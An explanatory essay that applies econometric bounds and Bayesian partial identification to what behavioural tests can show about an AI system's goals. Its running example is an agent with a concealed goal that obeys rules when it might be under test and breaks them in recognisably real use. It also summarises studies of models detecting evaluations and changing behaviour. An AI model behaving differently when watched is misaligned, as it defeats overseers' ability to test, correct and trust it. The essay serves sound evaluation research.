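# Bounds, single priors and sets of priors: how to state what is known about an AI system's goals

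## What tests can and cannot settle about an AI's goal

Before releasing an AI system, its developer tests it and uses the results to argue that release is safe. Part of the argument concerns capability, meaning what the system could do if it tried, and part concerns motivation, meaning what it would try to do. A safety claim about motivation is a statement about what a trained system pursues, offered as a reason to expect acceptable behaviour in untested situations. Reading the code gives little help with such a claim, because engineers do not write a modern system's goal into it. Training adjusts the system's numerical parameters until its behaviour scores well, and more than one goal can produce such behaviour. The main evidence is the record of the system's behaviour in tests, which may fit several goals, some harmless and some dangerous.

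Econometricians, who develop the statistics that economists use, face the same difficulty, because in many of their problems several answers remain possible however much data they collect. They call the unknown quantity in such a problem set-identified or partially identified, and they have argued for decades over what to report about it. Prior-free bounds give the lowest and highest values that remain possible, without assigning probabilities to the values between them. This approach owes most to the economist Charles Manski. Single-prior Bayesian analysis starts from one assignment of probabilities to the possible answers, updates it on the data and reports the result. Robust Bayes updates every assignment in a set and reports the range of results.

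### The goal, the rate and the harm

A test record supports some kinds of claims about an AI's motivation better than others. A claim can be about the goal itself, such as "The system pursues the goal its developer intended." It can be about the rate of bad behaviour in use, such as "The system will break its rules in fewer than one in a thousand situations." It can also be about expected harm, such as "Release will cause less than a million dollars of damage a year on average." Expected harm is how often violations occur multiplied by how much damage each one does, averaged over the possibilities and weighted by their probability.

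The claims that a system has no dangerous goal, that it rarely breaks rules and that it does little harm can be true or false separately. A system with a dangerous goal may never act on it because its job gives it no opportunity, so the first claim is false even though the second is true. An agent that skips a required form in one case out of twenty breaks rules often but may do little harm. Wiping a hospital's records once a year would do great harm at a very low rate of violations.

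Claims about the goal, the rate and the expected harm also need different evidence. A claim about the goal needs tests that tell the candidate goals apart. A claim about the rate needs less, because the tests don't have to identify the goal if every goal that fits the record implies much the same behaviour in use. A claim about expected harm needs more, because somebody has to estimate the damage and, where the remaining goals imply different amounts of it, decide how much weight to give each goal.

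### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent does office work under a written set of rules, and its developer has narrowed the possibilities to three goal hypotheses. A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what a trained system pursues, specific enough to predict its behaviour both in tests and in use.

If the system has the intended goal, it never breaks a rule. If it has the visible proxy goal, it pursues something close to what the developer wanted and breaks a rule in 5% of situations, both in tests and in use. If it has the concealed goal, it follows the rules whenever it cannot rule out a test, which is the case in every test and in 90% of the situations it meets in use. In the other 10%, it can tell that it is not being tested, and it breaks a rule every time.

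The developer runs 100 tests and sees no violation.

| Goal hypothesis | Violation rate in tests | Violation rate in use | Probability of 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Visible proxy | 5% | 5% | about 0.006 |
| Concealed | 0% | 10% | 1 |

The last column gives the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the data the developer saw if that hypothesis is true. For the visible proxy, the likelihood is 0.95 to the power of 100 if the tests are independent. A prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the data come in, and a posterior does so afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood.

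Two doubts remain after the 100 tests, and more testing can reduce only the first. The first is sampling error. A system with the visible proxy goal could have passed by luck, which would happen about once in 170 attempts. A second batch of 100 clean tests would cut that chance to about one in 28,500, and further clean tests could make it as small as desired. The second doubt, that the system has the concealed goal, is an identification problem. The likelihood of that hypothesis is 1 after any number of clean tests, and so is the likelihood of the intended goal, so more of these tests cannot distinguish the two.

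Two terms from econometrics make the split precise. The reduced-form parameter is the part of the unknown that the data do pin down in the limit. Here it is the long-run rate of violations in tests; call it φ. The identified set is everything that would remain possible after unlimited data of the kind available, given the assumptions made. With three hypotheses it takes two lines to write out:

- if φ = 5%, the identified set is {visible proxy};
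- if φ = 0, the identified set is {intended, concealed}.

Unlimited clean tests establish only that φ = 0. They don't show whether the goal is harmless or dangerous, and the rate in use could still be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

In the definition of the identified set, "of the kind available" means that a different kind of data can shrink the set. Records of ordinary use would quickly separate the intended goal from the concealed one, at one violation in ten situations, but the developer has to release the system to collect them. The phrase "given the assumptions made" means that the set can leave out goals that fit the record if the list of hypotheses is incomplete. For example, a goal on which the system behaves perfectly until some date next year would also fit the record, but the table omits it because the example doesn't include it as a hypothesis.

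### Many rewards, one behaviour

The oldest formal result of this sort comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which is the attempt to work out an agent's objective from its actions. The field represents an objective as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the agent's behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the agent's whole policy, which is as much as unlimited observation in that environment could ever yield. Even then several reward functions typically fit. A small case shows how:

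- Reward A: honest work is worth 1, cheating is worth 0.
- Reward B: honest work is worth 1, cheating is worth 0.9.

An agent that maximises either reward works honestly every time, so even an infinitely long record of its choices would be the same under both. Suppose honest work becomes harder, which lowers its value by 0.2 to 0.8 under both rewards. Cheating is worth 0 under reward A, so the agent still works honestly. Under reward B cheating is worth 0.9, so the agent cheats.

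The example assumes an agent that always picks the best option. A less perfect agent might occasionally cheat under reward B, because the two options are so close, and this would reveal something about its reward. Skalse and Abate therefore work out the ambiguity separately for different assumptions about how an agent turns reward into action, which they call behavioural models. They cover agents that act optimally and two standard models of agents that choose with some randomness. An observer who assumes the wrong behavioural model may also infer the wrong reward, even from perfect data.

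Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in reward A doesn't change the agent's choices in any environment, so a safety assessor doesn't need to know which version the agent has. The ambiguity matters only when rewards lead to the same choices in the tests but different choices in use. Better tests can remove some of that ambiguity. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments narrows the set of possible rewards. In the case above, a single test in which honest work is harder would distinguish A from B. If this were the whole problem, the remedy would be to test more widely.

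### Systems that respond to signs of testing

Wider testing helps less when a system conceals its goal, because its behaviour then depends on whether it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives conditions under which no test of behaviour can expose such a system. The formal setting includes a test protocol, which can produce only a finite set of interaction histories, and a space of hypotheses, each of which fixes how the system acts after any history. It also includes a signal, which is anything the system can observe that correlates with being under test. The signal can be as faint as regularities in how testers phrase their prompts or a difference in the amount of noise in the interaction.

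The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set of histories that the protocol can produce.
2. The hypotheses include some under which the system's actions may depend on the signal.
3. There are two different hypotheses under which the system acts identically on all those histories and differently somewhere outside them.

So no test using this protocol can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's replies, averaged over the values the signal takes during tests. The replies are the same under both hypotheses, so every history is equally probable under both, and so is every data set, score or summary made from histories. The word "finite" in the first assumption limits the variety of histories, not the number of runs, so even repeating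 the protocol a million times does not help distinguish the two hypotheses.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. A sceptic can fairly object that the theorem gives no reason to think training ever produces such a pair of goals, let alone often. Santos-Grueiro does not claim otherwise, and presents the result as conditional and "not intended as a universal impossibility result", leaving room for constraints that would fix a system's behaviour outside the tested histories. The paper also demonstrates, with a small language model, that compliance which depends on signs of testing can exist, but which goals training tends to produce is a separate dispute. The theorem does show that a developer who wants to infer the intended goal from a clean record must reject one of the assumptions, which takes evidence or argument from outside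 the record.

The result covers accidental failures as well as strategic ones. One system may have learned in training to rely on a feature that tests always happen to contain, and go wrong when the feature is missing. Another may follow the rules in tests in order to pass them. Santos-Grueiro calls the first case fragility and the second strategic dependence, and points out that they look the same in tests. The difference hardly matters for a claim about the rate of violations, but it matters a great deal for a claim about the goal.

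A companion result limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Suppose the two settings are equally likely beforehand, and let *I* be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about whether the system is in a test or in use. The probability of any kind of behaviour then differs between the settings by at most √(2*I*). If tests and use look exactly alike, *I* is zero and each kind of behaviour is equally likely in both, whatever the system's goal.

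In the worked example, the signal is a cue that the situation is clearly not a test. It is absent from every test and present in 10% of situations in use. That makes *I* about 0.036 in natural units, roughly a twentieth of the information the system would need to tell tests from use every time. The bound then permits a difference of up to 27 percentage points, and the concealed goal produces a difference of 10. Because so little information is enough to allow this difference, a developer who hopes to rule out the concealed goal by making tests realistic has to make them very realistic.

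### How often models recognise tests

Researchers have now made many measurements that bear on whether the second assumption describes real systems. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest; among Anthropic's Claude models, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89.

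These scores depend a good deal on method. Which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked, enough to change the ranking of models. Li and colleagues also treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that fails when asked directly is unlikely to succeed without being asked. That reading assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked and which is hard to take for granted in a study of whether models behave differently under test.

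Counting how often a model remarks, unasked, that it may be in a test gives a lower limit on how often it notices, because a model can notice without saying so. The counts vary enormously. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its environments. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being under test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Infobae also reports OpenAI's view that the ability to detect tests grows with each generation of models, so an environment that one generation took for real may look artificial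 to the next.

The 10% in the worked example is an assumption, and none of these figures corresponds to it. It is the share of real situations in which a system can be *sure* it is not in a test. A ranking score does not measure how sure a system is, and a model can fail to mention a test without having concluded that the situation is real.

Recognising a test is also different from acting on that recognition, and the evidence here is mixed. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in the tests than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points in Infobae's account, whereas a system with the concealed goal would behave better in tests. Telling the models that they were under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective of the evaluation raised their success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. The tests matched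 real cases only approximately. Still, a gap in either direction means that the rate in tests is a poor estimate of the rate in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two further studies, one finding that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on its behaviour, the other that recognising a test and acting on the recognition are separate abilities.

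Newer models give more cause for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw. The work took a couple of days and covered very few scenarios, and peralice calls it tentative, but a model concealing its goal would also need to behave better when it thought it was being tested.

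Anthropic's audits of the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested affects the model's behaviour, but they don't show in which direction. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each audit transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behaviour. This objection is serious because a reader who knows only that awareness of a test shaped some choice in 43% of the transcripts cannot correct the observed violation rate up or down.

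*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers, gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of tests as one reason it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment. Other kinds of data may help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes 2025 work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. In the terms of the worked example, this method can shrink the identified set without releasing the system. It has worked on a model that the researchers had themselves trained to behave differently under test, which is an easier case than a goal nobody knows about.

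### A study that did read motivations from behaviour

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) seems to contradict all this, because it inferred the motivations of AI agents from their actions with 98% to 100% accuracy. The researchers had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text-based dungeon game with moral dilemmas and objects to take or leave. A prompt gave each agent one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the good-to-evil and lawful-to-chaotic grid of *Dungeons & Dragons*. The researchers then trained classifiers on 7,232 labelled games and tested them on 1,559 others.

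The study's design explains the high accuracy. There were only four possible motivations, so random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The researchers had assigned the motivation in every game, so they could train on thousands of labelled examples, whereas no developer has a labelled collection of systems with known concealed goals. The game included objects chosen to reveal the motivations, such as a heavy golden idol that a wealth-seeker takes and a player in a hurry leaves behind. The researchers kept only games in which the player scored at least 70% for acting in character. No player had any reason to hide its motivation, and one that hid it well would have scored as out of character and might have been excluded from the data.

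The four motivations produce different behaviour in the tests, so enough data will separate them, just as it will separate the visible proxy goal from the intended one. No two of them produce the same test behaviour, as the intended goal and the concealed one do. If the researchers had added a fifth motivation, a wealth-seeker that plays exactly like a speed-seeker whenever someone is watching, their classifiers would have had no data for telling those two apart.

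The same study comes closer to that case with its nine belief systems. The best classifier identified them with 34% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%, and recovered about 16% of the available information, against 97% for motivations. Starace and Soule attribute this to actions that several belief systems share. For example, a player may help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance. To make the beliefs easier to identify, they raised the share of locations with a moral dilemma from 30% to 81%. Together with data on the questions the players asked, this increased the accuracy of one type of classifier from 19% to 23%. They leave open whether the behaviour lacks the rest of the information, which would be an identification problem, or the classifiers they tried failed to extract it, which would be a weakness of the method.

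The classifiers' success with motivations also did not carry over well to other models. When three other language models played the game, the same classifiers, without retraining, identified motivations with 59% to 64% accuracy. They recognised wealth-seekers but failed on safety-seekers in every model's games. A developer who trained a classifier on one system and used it on another would face a similar problem, and the classifier could fail on the motivation that mattered.

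## Computing bounds that need no prior

A developer who cannot tell whether a system has the intended goal or a concealed one can still bound how often it will break rules in use. The method comes from Manski's work on missing data. A pollster knows what the respondents said and how many people did not respond, but not what those people would have said. Similarly, the developer knows how the system behaves in situations that resemble tests, but has no data on other situations.

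### From missing data to a bound

The derivation starts from the law of total probability. This law states that the overall probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in separate cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, applies it to a population in which some outcomes are missing. For the office agent, the two cases are situations that resemble tests, which make up 90% of use, and situations that the system can recognise as real, which make up the other 10%:

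rate in use = 0.9 × (rate in test-like situations) + 0.1 × (rate in recognisably real situations)

Suppose the developer has run enough clean tests to establish that the first rate is zero. No test gives evidence about the second rate, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. With the first rate at zero, the violation rate in use is 0.1 times the second rate, so it lies in [0, 0.10]. This calculation requires no assumption about how likely any goal is.

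The width of such a bound always equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, which is 10% here however many tests the developer runs. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. After only 100 clean tests, the rate in test-like situations could still be about 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would raise the upper limit to about 12.7%.

Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, proves that the bound on an average is sharp, meaning that every value in it is consistent with the data and assumptions. This is easy to check for the office agent. A system that breaks a rule in 30% of recognisably real situations passes every test and has a violation rate of 3% in use. Varying the 30% from 0% to 100% produces every violation rate from 0% to 10%.

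If the three hypotheses in the worked example are the only possibilities, the rate in use is either 0% or 10%, and the interval includes rates that none of them produces. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call such a set an outer identified set, meaning that it certainly contains the truth but the same assumptions support a stronger conclusion. An assessor who doubts that a system with a concealed goal would break a rule at *every* safe opportunity should still prefer the interval.

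Besides the test results, the calculation requires the share of use that resembles tests. If the developer knows only that this share is at least 80%, the upper limit rises to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in test-like situations as it does in tests, which is reasonable only if the system cannot tell the two apart.

### Why the same tests leave the goal open

Even unlimited clean tests do not settle the claim "The goal is concealed," so the bound on its probability is [0, 1], the same as before the first test.

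The formula for missing data gives a narrower bound for a violation rate than for a goal. A violation rate is an average over many situations, and the tests cover 90% of them, so only 10% are missing. A goal is a single fact about the system that no test observes directly, so the missing share is 100% and the bound is as wide as possible. A developer can therefore bound the violation rate without knowing the goal.

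Bounding expected harm also requires a cap on the damage a violation can do. If at most 10% of situations involve a violation and none can cost more than $10,000, the average damage per situation lies between $0 and $1,000. Without a cap, the average has no upper bound, because a very rare disaster could outweigh everything the developer observed. Molinari shows that percentiles avoid this problem. In this example, the median damage is zero however bad the violations are, because at least 90% of situations involve none. For the same reason, the median is of little use to someone worried about a single catastrophe.

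### Narrowing the bound with assumptions

An assessor who wants a narrower bound has to assume something about the recognisably real situations. One option is a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how far the unobserved rate can differ from the observed one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend such assumptions as a middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming enough to produce a single answer. Here is their effect on the office agent:

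| Assumption about recognisably real situations | Violation rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 10% |
| The system breaks a rule in at most half of them | 0% to 5% |
| The system breaks a rule in at most a fifth of them | 0% to 2% |
| The system behaves exactly as it does in tests | 0% |

The assumption in the last row corresponds to what statisticians call missing at random, which means that the missing outcomes follow the same pattern as the observed ones. Pollsters rely on it when they treat non-respondents as similar to respondents who share characteristics such as age and sex. Economists distrust it where people's own choices determine which data are missing. For example, people who would earn very little may choose not to work, so observed wages are higher on average than the wages everyone could earn. The same distrust makes sense for the office agent, because under the concealed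 goal the system misbehaves exactly where the developer has no data. Assuming that it behaves the same way there as in the observed cases therefore rules out the concealed goal.

The middle rows need evidence too. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could combine follow-up studies of non-respondents with election results to learn how much non-respondents' preferences tend to differ from respondents'. They warn that past gaps are useful only if they were measured well and conditions have stayed similar. An AI developer could look at gaps between tests and real use in earlier models, such as those that Hsu and Arnesen found, but a new model may recognise tests better than its predecessors did. Molinari describes starting with what the data alone establish, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the bound. Readers can then use the bound in the last row whose assumptions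 they accept.

Intersection bounds narrow the range by combining several bounds on the same quantity. Manski gives an example with three clinicians. A researcher finds that the probability of survival lies in [0.4, 0.7] for the first clinician's patients, [0.2, 0.6] for the second's and [0.5, 1] for the third's. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three intervals. The highest lower limit is 0.5 and the lowest upper limit is 0.6, so the combined bound is [0.5, 0.6]. Removing the first clinician's interval would not change this bound, even though that interval is the narrowest of the three.

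A developer with several test regimes can do the same calculation. Suppose the office agent works in accounts, purchasing and payroll, and each department has its own tests. The tests resemble 90% of situations in accounts, 80% in purchasing and 97% in payroll, and the agent passes them all. The bounds on its violation rate in use are then 0% to 10% in accounts, 0% to 20% in purchasing and 0% to 3% in payroll. If the rate is the same in all three departments, it is at most 3%.

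This shared-rate assumption is plausible for some faults, such as misreading an ambiguous rule that comes up equally often in every department. It is false for a system with the concealed goal, which breaks a rule whenever it recognises a real situation and so has violation rates of 10%, 20% and 3%. The assumption therefore rules out the concealed goal before anyone runs a test, and the narrower bound gives no guarantee about a system that has this goal.

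Molinari points out that the shared-rate assumption must be false if the separate bounds have no value in common. If the system had broken a rule in 10% of the accounts tests, for example, the bound for accounts would be 9% to 19%, which does not overlap with the 0% to 3% bound for payroll. But if the system breaks no rules in any test, every interval starts at zero, so the intervals always overlap. A perfect test record can therefore never refute the assumption, and a system with a concealed goal would produce a perfect record.

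Several test regimes are more useful when they cover different parts of the same work. Suppose the first set of tests missed 10% of the work, and the developer builds more realistic accounts tests that cover six of those ten percentage points. If the system passes these as well, the missing share falls to 4%, and so does the upper limit. This doesn't assume that departments are alike, but it does assume that the system cannot recognise the new tests.

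### Predicting an agent in a new environment

The office agent's bound concerns a rate of violations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask instead which decision an agent will take in an environment where nobody has observed it. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, make these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a world model, meaning an account of what causes what in its environment.
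- The agent is "grounded": its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it.
- The agent chooses whatever its model predicts will give the highest expected utility, where utility is a score for how good an outcome is.
- The observer can see that score, which runs from 0 to 1, as well as the circumstances and the decisions.

The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which was at a certain level, *z*, in 40% of the observed patients. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at *z*. The observer knows how each treatment worked for patients who were at *z* without the second drug, but not what the AI believes would happen to the other 60% if the drug put them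 there.

The result is Manski's bound again, applied to the AI's own expectations. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the expected utility of a treatment once blood pressure is fixed lies between

P(level *z* and does well)

and

P(level *z* and does well) + P(not at level *z*),

where both probabilities come from observed use of that treatment. With treatment A, all of the 40% at level *z* did well, so the bound is [0.4, 1]. With treatment B, half of them did, so the bound is [0.2, 0.8].

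An observer can rule out B only if the lowest possible value for A is higher than the highest for B. Here the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so B remains possible. The same test for A gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so A remains possible too. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the observations perfectly. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A, but an AI with the second would choose B, even though A did better in the data.

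The test succeeds when the new conditions were already common in the observed data. Suppose 90% of observed patients had been at level *z*, and that treatment A worked for 80% of them and B for 50%. The bounds would be [0.72, 0.82] for A and [0.45, 0.55] for B, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that if their condition fails for every pair of decisions, the observer cannot rule out any decision from behaviour alone.

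Watching the agent in several environments can tighten the bound. If the agent is grounded in each, the observer takes the highest lower limit for one decision and the lowest upper limit for the other, as with the three clinicians. Combining the bounds is better justified here, because they all concern one agent's expectation about one new environment. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they observe.

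All these results assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, which the developer in the worked example does not know. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that pursues a private score instead of the measured one. Without any assumption connecting the two scores, each treatment could be better than the other by the full range of utility, and the observer learns nothing about the agent's choice. If a good measured outcome is also good by the private score at least 90% of the time, the two differences become −0.64 and −0.82, which are better than −1 but still rule out neither treatment. The developer would also need a reason to believe the 90% figure, and any such reason would already be evidence about the goal.

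A result about fairness resembles the empty bound on the concealed goal. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if it believes that changing a person's sex or race would not change the expected outcome of its decision. They prove that the bound on the difference the agent believes such a change would make always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so behaviour can never show that an agent intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair.

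### The case for reporting bounds

Manski defends bounds mainly as a remedy for what he calls incredible certitude, meaning exact conclusions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. For example, a developer might see no violations in tests and announce a violation rate of 0% in use, an error Manski calls wishful extrapolation. He blames incentives, since scientists gain from strong findings and the public wants simple recommendations. A company with a product to release also has a commercial incentive.

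Manski's rule of thumb is that conclusions lose credibility as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He also argues that weak assumptions create a domain of consensus among people who disagree about stronger ones. Suppose one assessor gives the concealed goal a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. Their best estimates of the violation rate in use are 0.1% and 5%, and no number of clean tests will make those estimates converge. Both can accept that the rate is at most 10%, as long as they agree about how much of use resembles tests. If they want to agree on a narrower range, they can see which extra assumption they need to discuss.

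A Bayesian might reply that the assessors should assign probabilities to the possibilities and state those probabilities openly. In 1977 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a similar approach for surveys, using a prior over the ways in which non-respondents might differ from respondents. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing such a prior, so using one produces false precision too. Their objection applies at least as strongly to the goals of AI systems, where there are fewer past cases to learn from.

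### Where bounds fail in practice

Bounds are often too wide to use. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a May 2024 poll on the US presidential election, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. With no assumption about the others, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a cautious worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran thought the resulting values too large to be useful.

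A safety assessor would face this problem whenever the standard for release is strict. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the office agent breaks a rule in fewer than one situation in a thousand. The bound of 0% to 10% is too wide to support or refute this claim. The developer could support it without further assumptions only if the tests resembled more than 99.9% of the situations in use. The bound on the concealed goal is worse, because it is [0, 1] for every system that passes the tests. A developer could not use it to compare two systems or to show that a change in training had helped.

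Manski answers that researchers with a wide bound should admit that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted. That is a fair point about honesty, but it does not tell the developer whether to release the system. For decisions like this, Manski turns to rules such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

A second complaint is that bounds discard real knowledge. A bound changes only when evidence rules out a possibility, but much useful evidence just makes a possibility less likely. Suppose researchers trained a thousand similar systems, examined them all by some reliable method and found concealed goals in two. Most people would then think a concealed goal unlikely in the next system. The bound for that system would still be [0, 1], because a concealed goal is still possible. An assessor who reported only the bound would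 give the same report if half of the thousand systems had concealed goals.

Kline and Tamer describe this problem more generally, saying that researchers typically believe more than their formal assumptions state, so the identified set reflects only part of what they believe. Dominitz and Manski accept that knowledge can go unused, and use "nihilist" for someone who ignores credible information when making a decision. They add that assuming nothing about missing data is not nihilistic when researchers understand little about why the data are missing.

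The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much anyone knows about the goals that training produces, and on whether that knowledge can be stated as a firm limit. The calculation can use a firm limit such as "The system breaks a rule in at most a fifth of recognisably real situations". "Concealed goals are rare" sets no such limit, and an assessor who turned it into "This system has no concealed goal" would get a narrow bound only by treating an unlikely possibility as impossible.

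A bound computed without a prior still depends on which possibilities the assessor includes, and leaving one out has much the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero. The worked example leaves out a goal that would lead the system to behave perfectly until some date next year and then break a rule in every situation. If the assessor adds this goal to the list, the upper limit on the later violation rate rises from 10% to 100%. The original calculation excluded the goal by counting 90% of situations in use as test-like, which assumes that the system does not respond to the date.

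Manski concedes that the list of possibilities, which decision theorists call the state space, is subjective, though not arbitrary, since theory and data should inform it. He also accepts that it contains only known unknowns and leaves out what the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, meaning explanations that nobody has yet thought of. He offers no firm test of which possibilities are credible enough to include, and remarks that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other.

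Dominitz and Manski explain that making the list too short or too long can affect a decision. If the list is too short, an option may look worse than another in every listed case but be better in a missing one. For example, an assessor who left out the concealed goal might see no possible benefit in holding the office agent back after unlimited clean tests. If the list is too long, hardly any option can be rejected. An assessor who included every imaginable goal would report 0% to 100% for every system.

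Three careful assessors could thus report a rate of 0%, a range of 0% to 10% and a range of 0% to 100% from the same clean record, all without using a prior. Unless each report lists the goals its assessor considered, readers cannot tell that the assessors disagreed about which goals to include.

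## Updating a single prior and finding the part the data never change

A developer cannot learn from prior-free bounds how likely the office agent is to have the concealed goal. A Bayesian assessor gets this probability by updating a prior over the goal hypotheses.

Suppose the assessor starts with 60% for the intended goal, 30% for the visible proxy and 10% for the concealed goal. The assessor multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of 100 clean tests under that goal, adds up the products and divides each product by the total.

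| Goal hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 60% | 1 | 0.6000 | 85.5% |
| Visible proxy | 30% | 0.0059 | 0.0018 | 0.25% |
| Concealed | 10% | 1 | 0.1000 | 14.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.7018 | 100% |

The tests have nearly ruled out the visible proxy, to which the assessor had given 30%. Nearly all of that probability has shifted to the other two goals, in proportion to what they already had, so the probability of the concealed goal has risen from 10% to 14.2% even though the record is perfect. The odds of concealed to intended are still 1 to 6, as they were before the tests.

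The concealed share is the probability of the concealed goal given that the system has one of the two goals that always pass the tests. Here it is 10/70, or about 14.3%. As clean tests accumulate, the probability of the concealed goal rises toward a limit of 14.3%. After 100 clean tests, a million more would raise it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

A second assessor thinks concealed goals are rare and starts with probabilities of 69% for the intended goal, 30% for the visible proxy and 1% for the concealed goal. After the same tests, these become about 98.3%, 0.25% and 1.4%. The assessors disagreed about the concealed goal by a factor of ten before the tests and still do. The first assessor now expects a violation rate of 1.44% in use, and the second expects 0.16%. If the developer had promised fewer than one violation in 500 situations, the system would pass by the second estimate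 and fail by the first.

### Splitting the prior in two

The assessors did learn something about the goal from the tests. They would have learned more from a single violation, which would have reduced the probability of the concealed goal to zero, because only the visible proxy goal leads to violations in tests. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains how this is consistent with the fixed odds. Data can be informative about an unidentified quantity overall and yet uninformative about it once the identified part is known. The economist Dale Poirier stressed the same distinction in 1998.

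A short derivation separates the two parts. Write θ for the goal and D for the test record, and keep φ for the long-run violation rate in tests. Any prior over the two unknowns is a product:

p(φ, θ) = p(φ) × p(θ | φ)

The probability of the record depends on the goal only through φ, so the likelihood is p(D | φ). Bayes' rule then gives

p(φ, θ | D) = [p(D | φ) × p(φ) / p(D)] × p(θ | φ) = p(φ | D) × p(θ | φ)

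The data change p(φ) to p(φ | D) but do not change p(θ | φ). This unchanged part is the unrevisable prior, the part of a prior that divides belief among hypotheses with identical predictions for the data. For the first assessor, p(φ = 0) rises from 70% to 99.75%, while the probability of the concealed goal given φ = 0 stays at 1/7. Multiplying 99.75% by 1/7 gives the 14.2% in the table.

Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, trace this insight back at least to a 1974 paper by Joseph Kadane. According to Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, Poirier showed how widely it applies, and Paul Gustafson illustrated it in a series of later works. Gustafson's applications include clinical trials in which patients do not follow their assigned treatment. Florens and Simoni single out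 the unusual approach in his 2005 paper. Statisticians often simplify an unidentified model until the data can identify everything in it, but Gustafson proposed expanding the model and relying partly on the prior. For the office agent, simplifying would mean dropping the concealed goal from the list, and so assuming that the danger does not exist.

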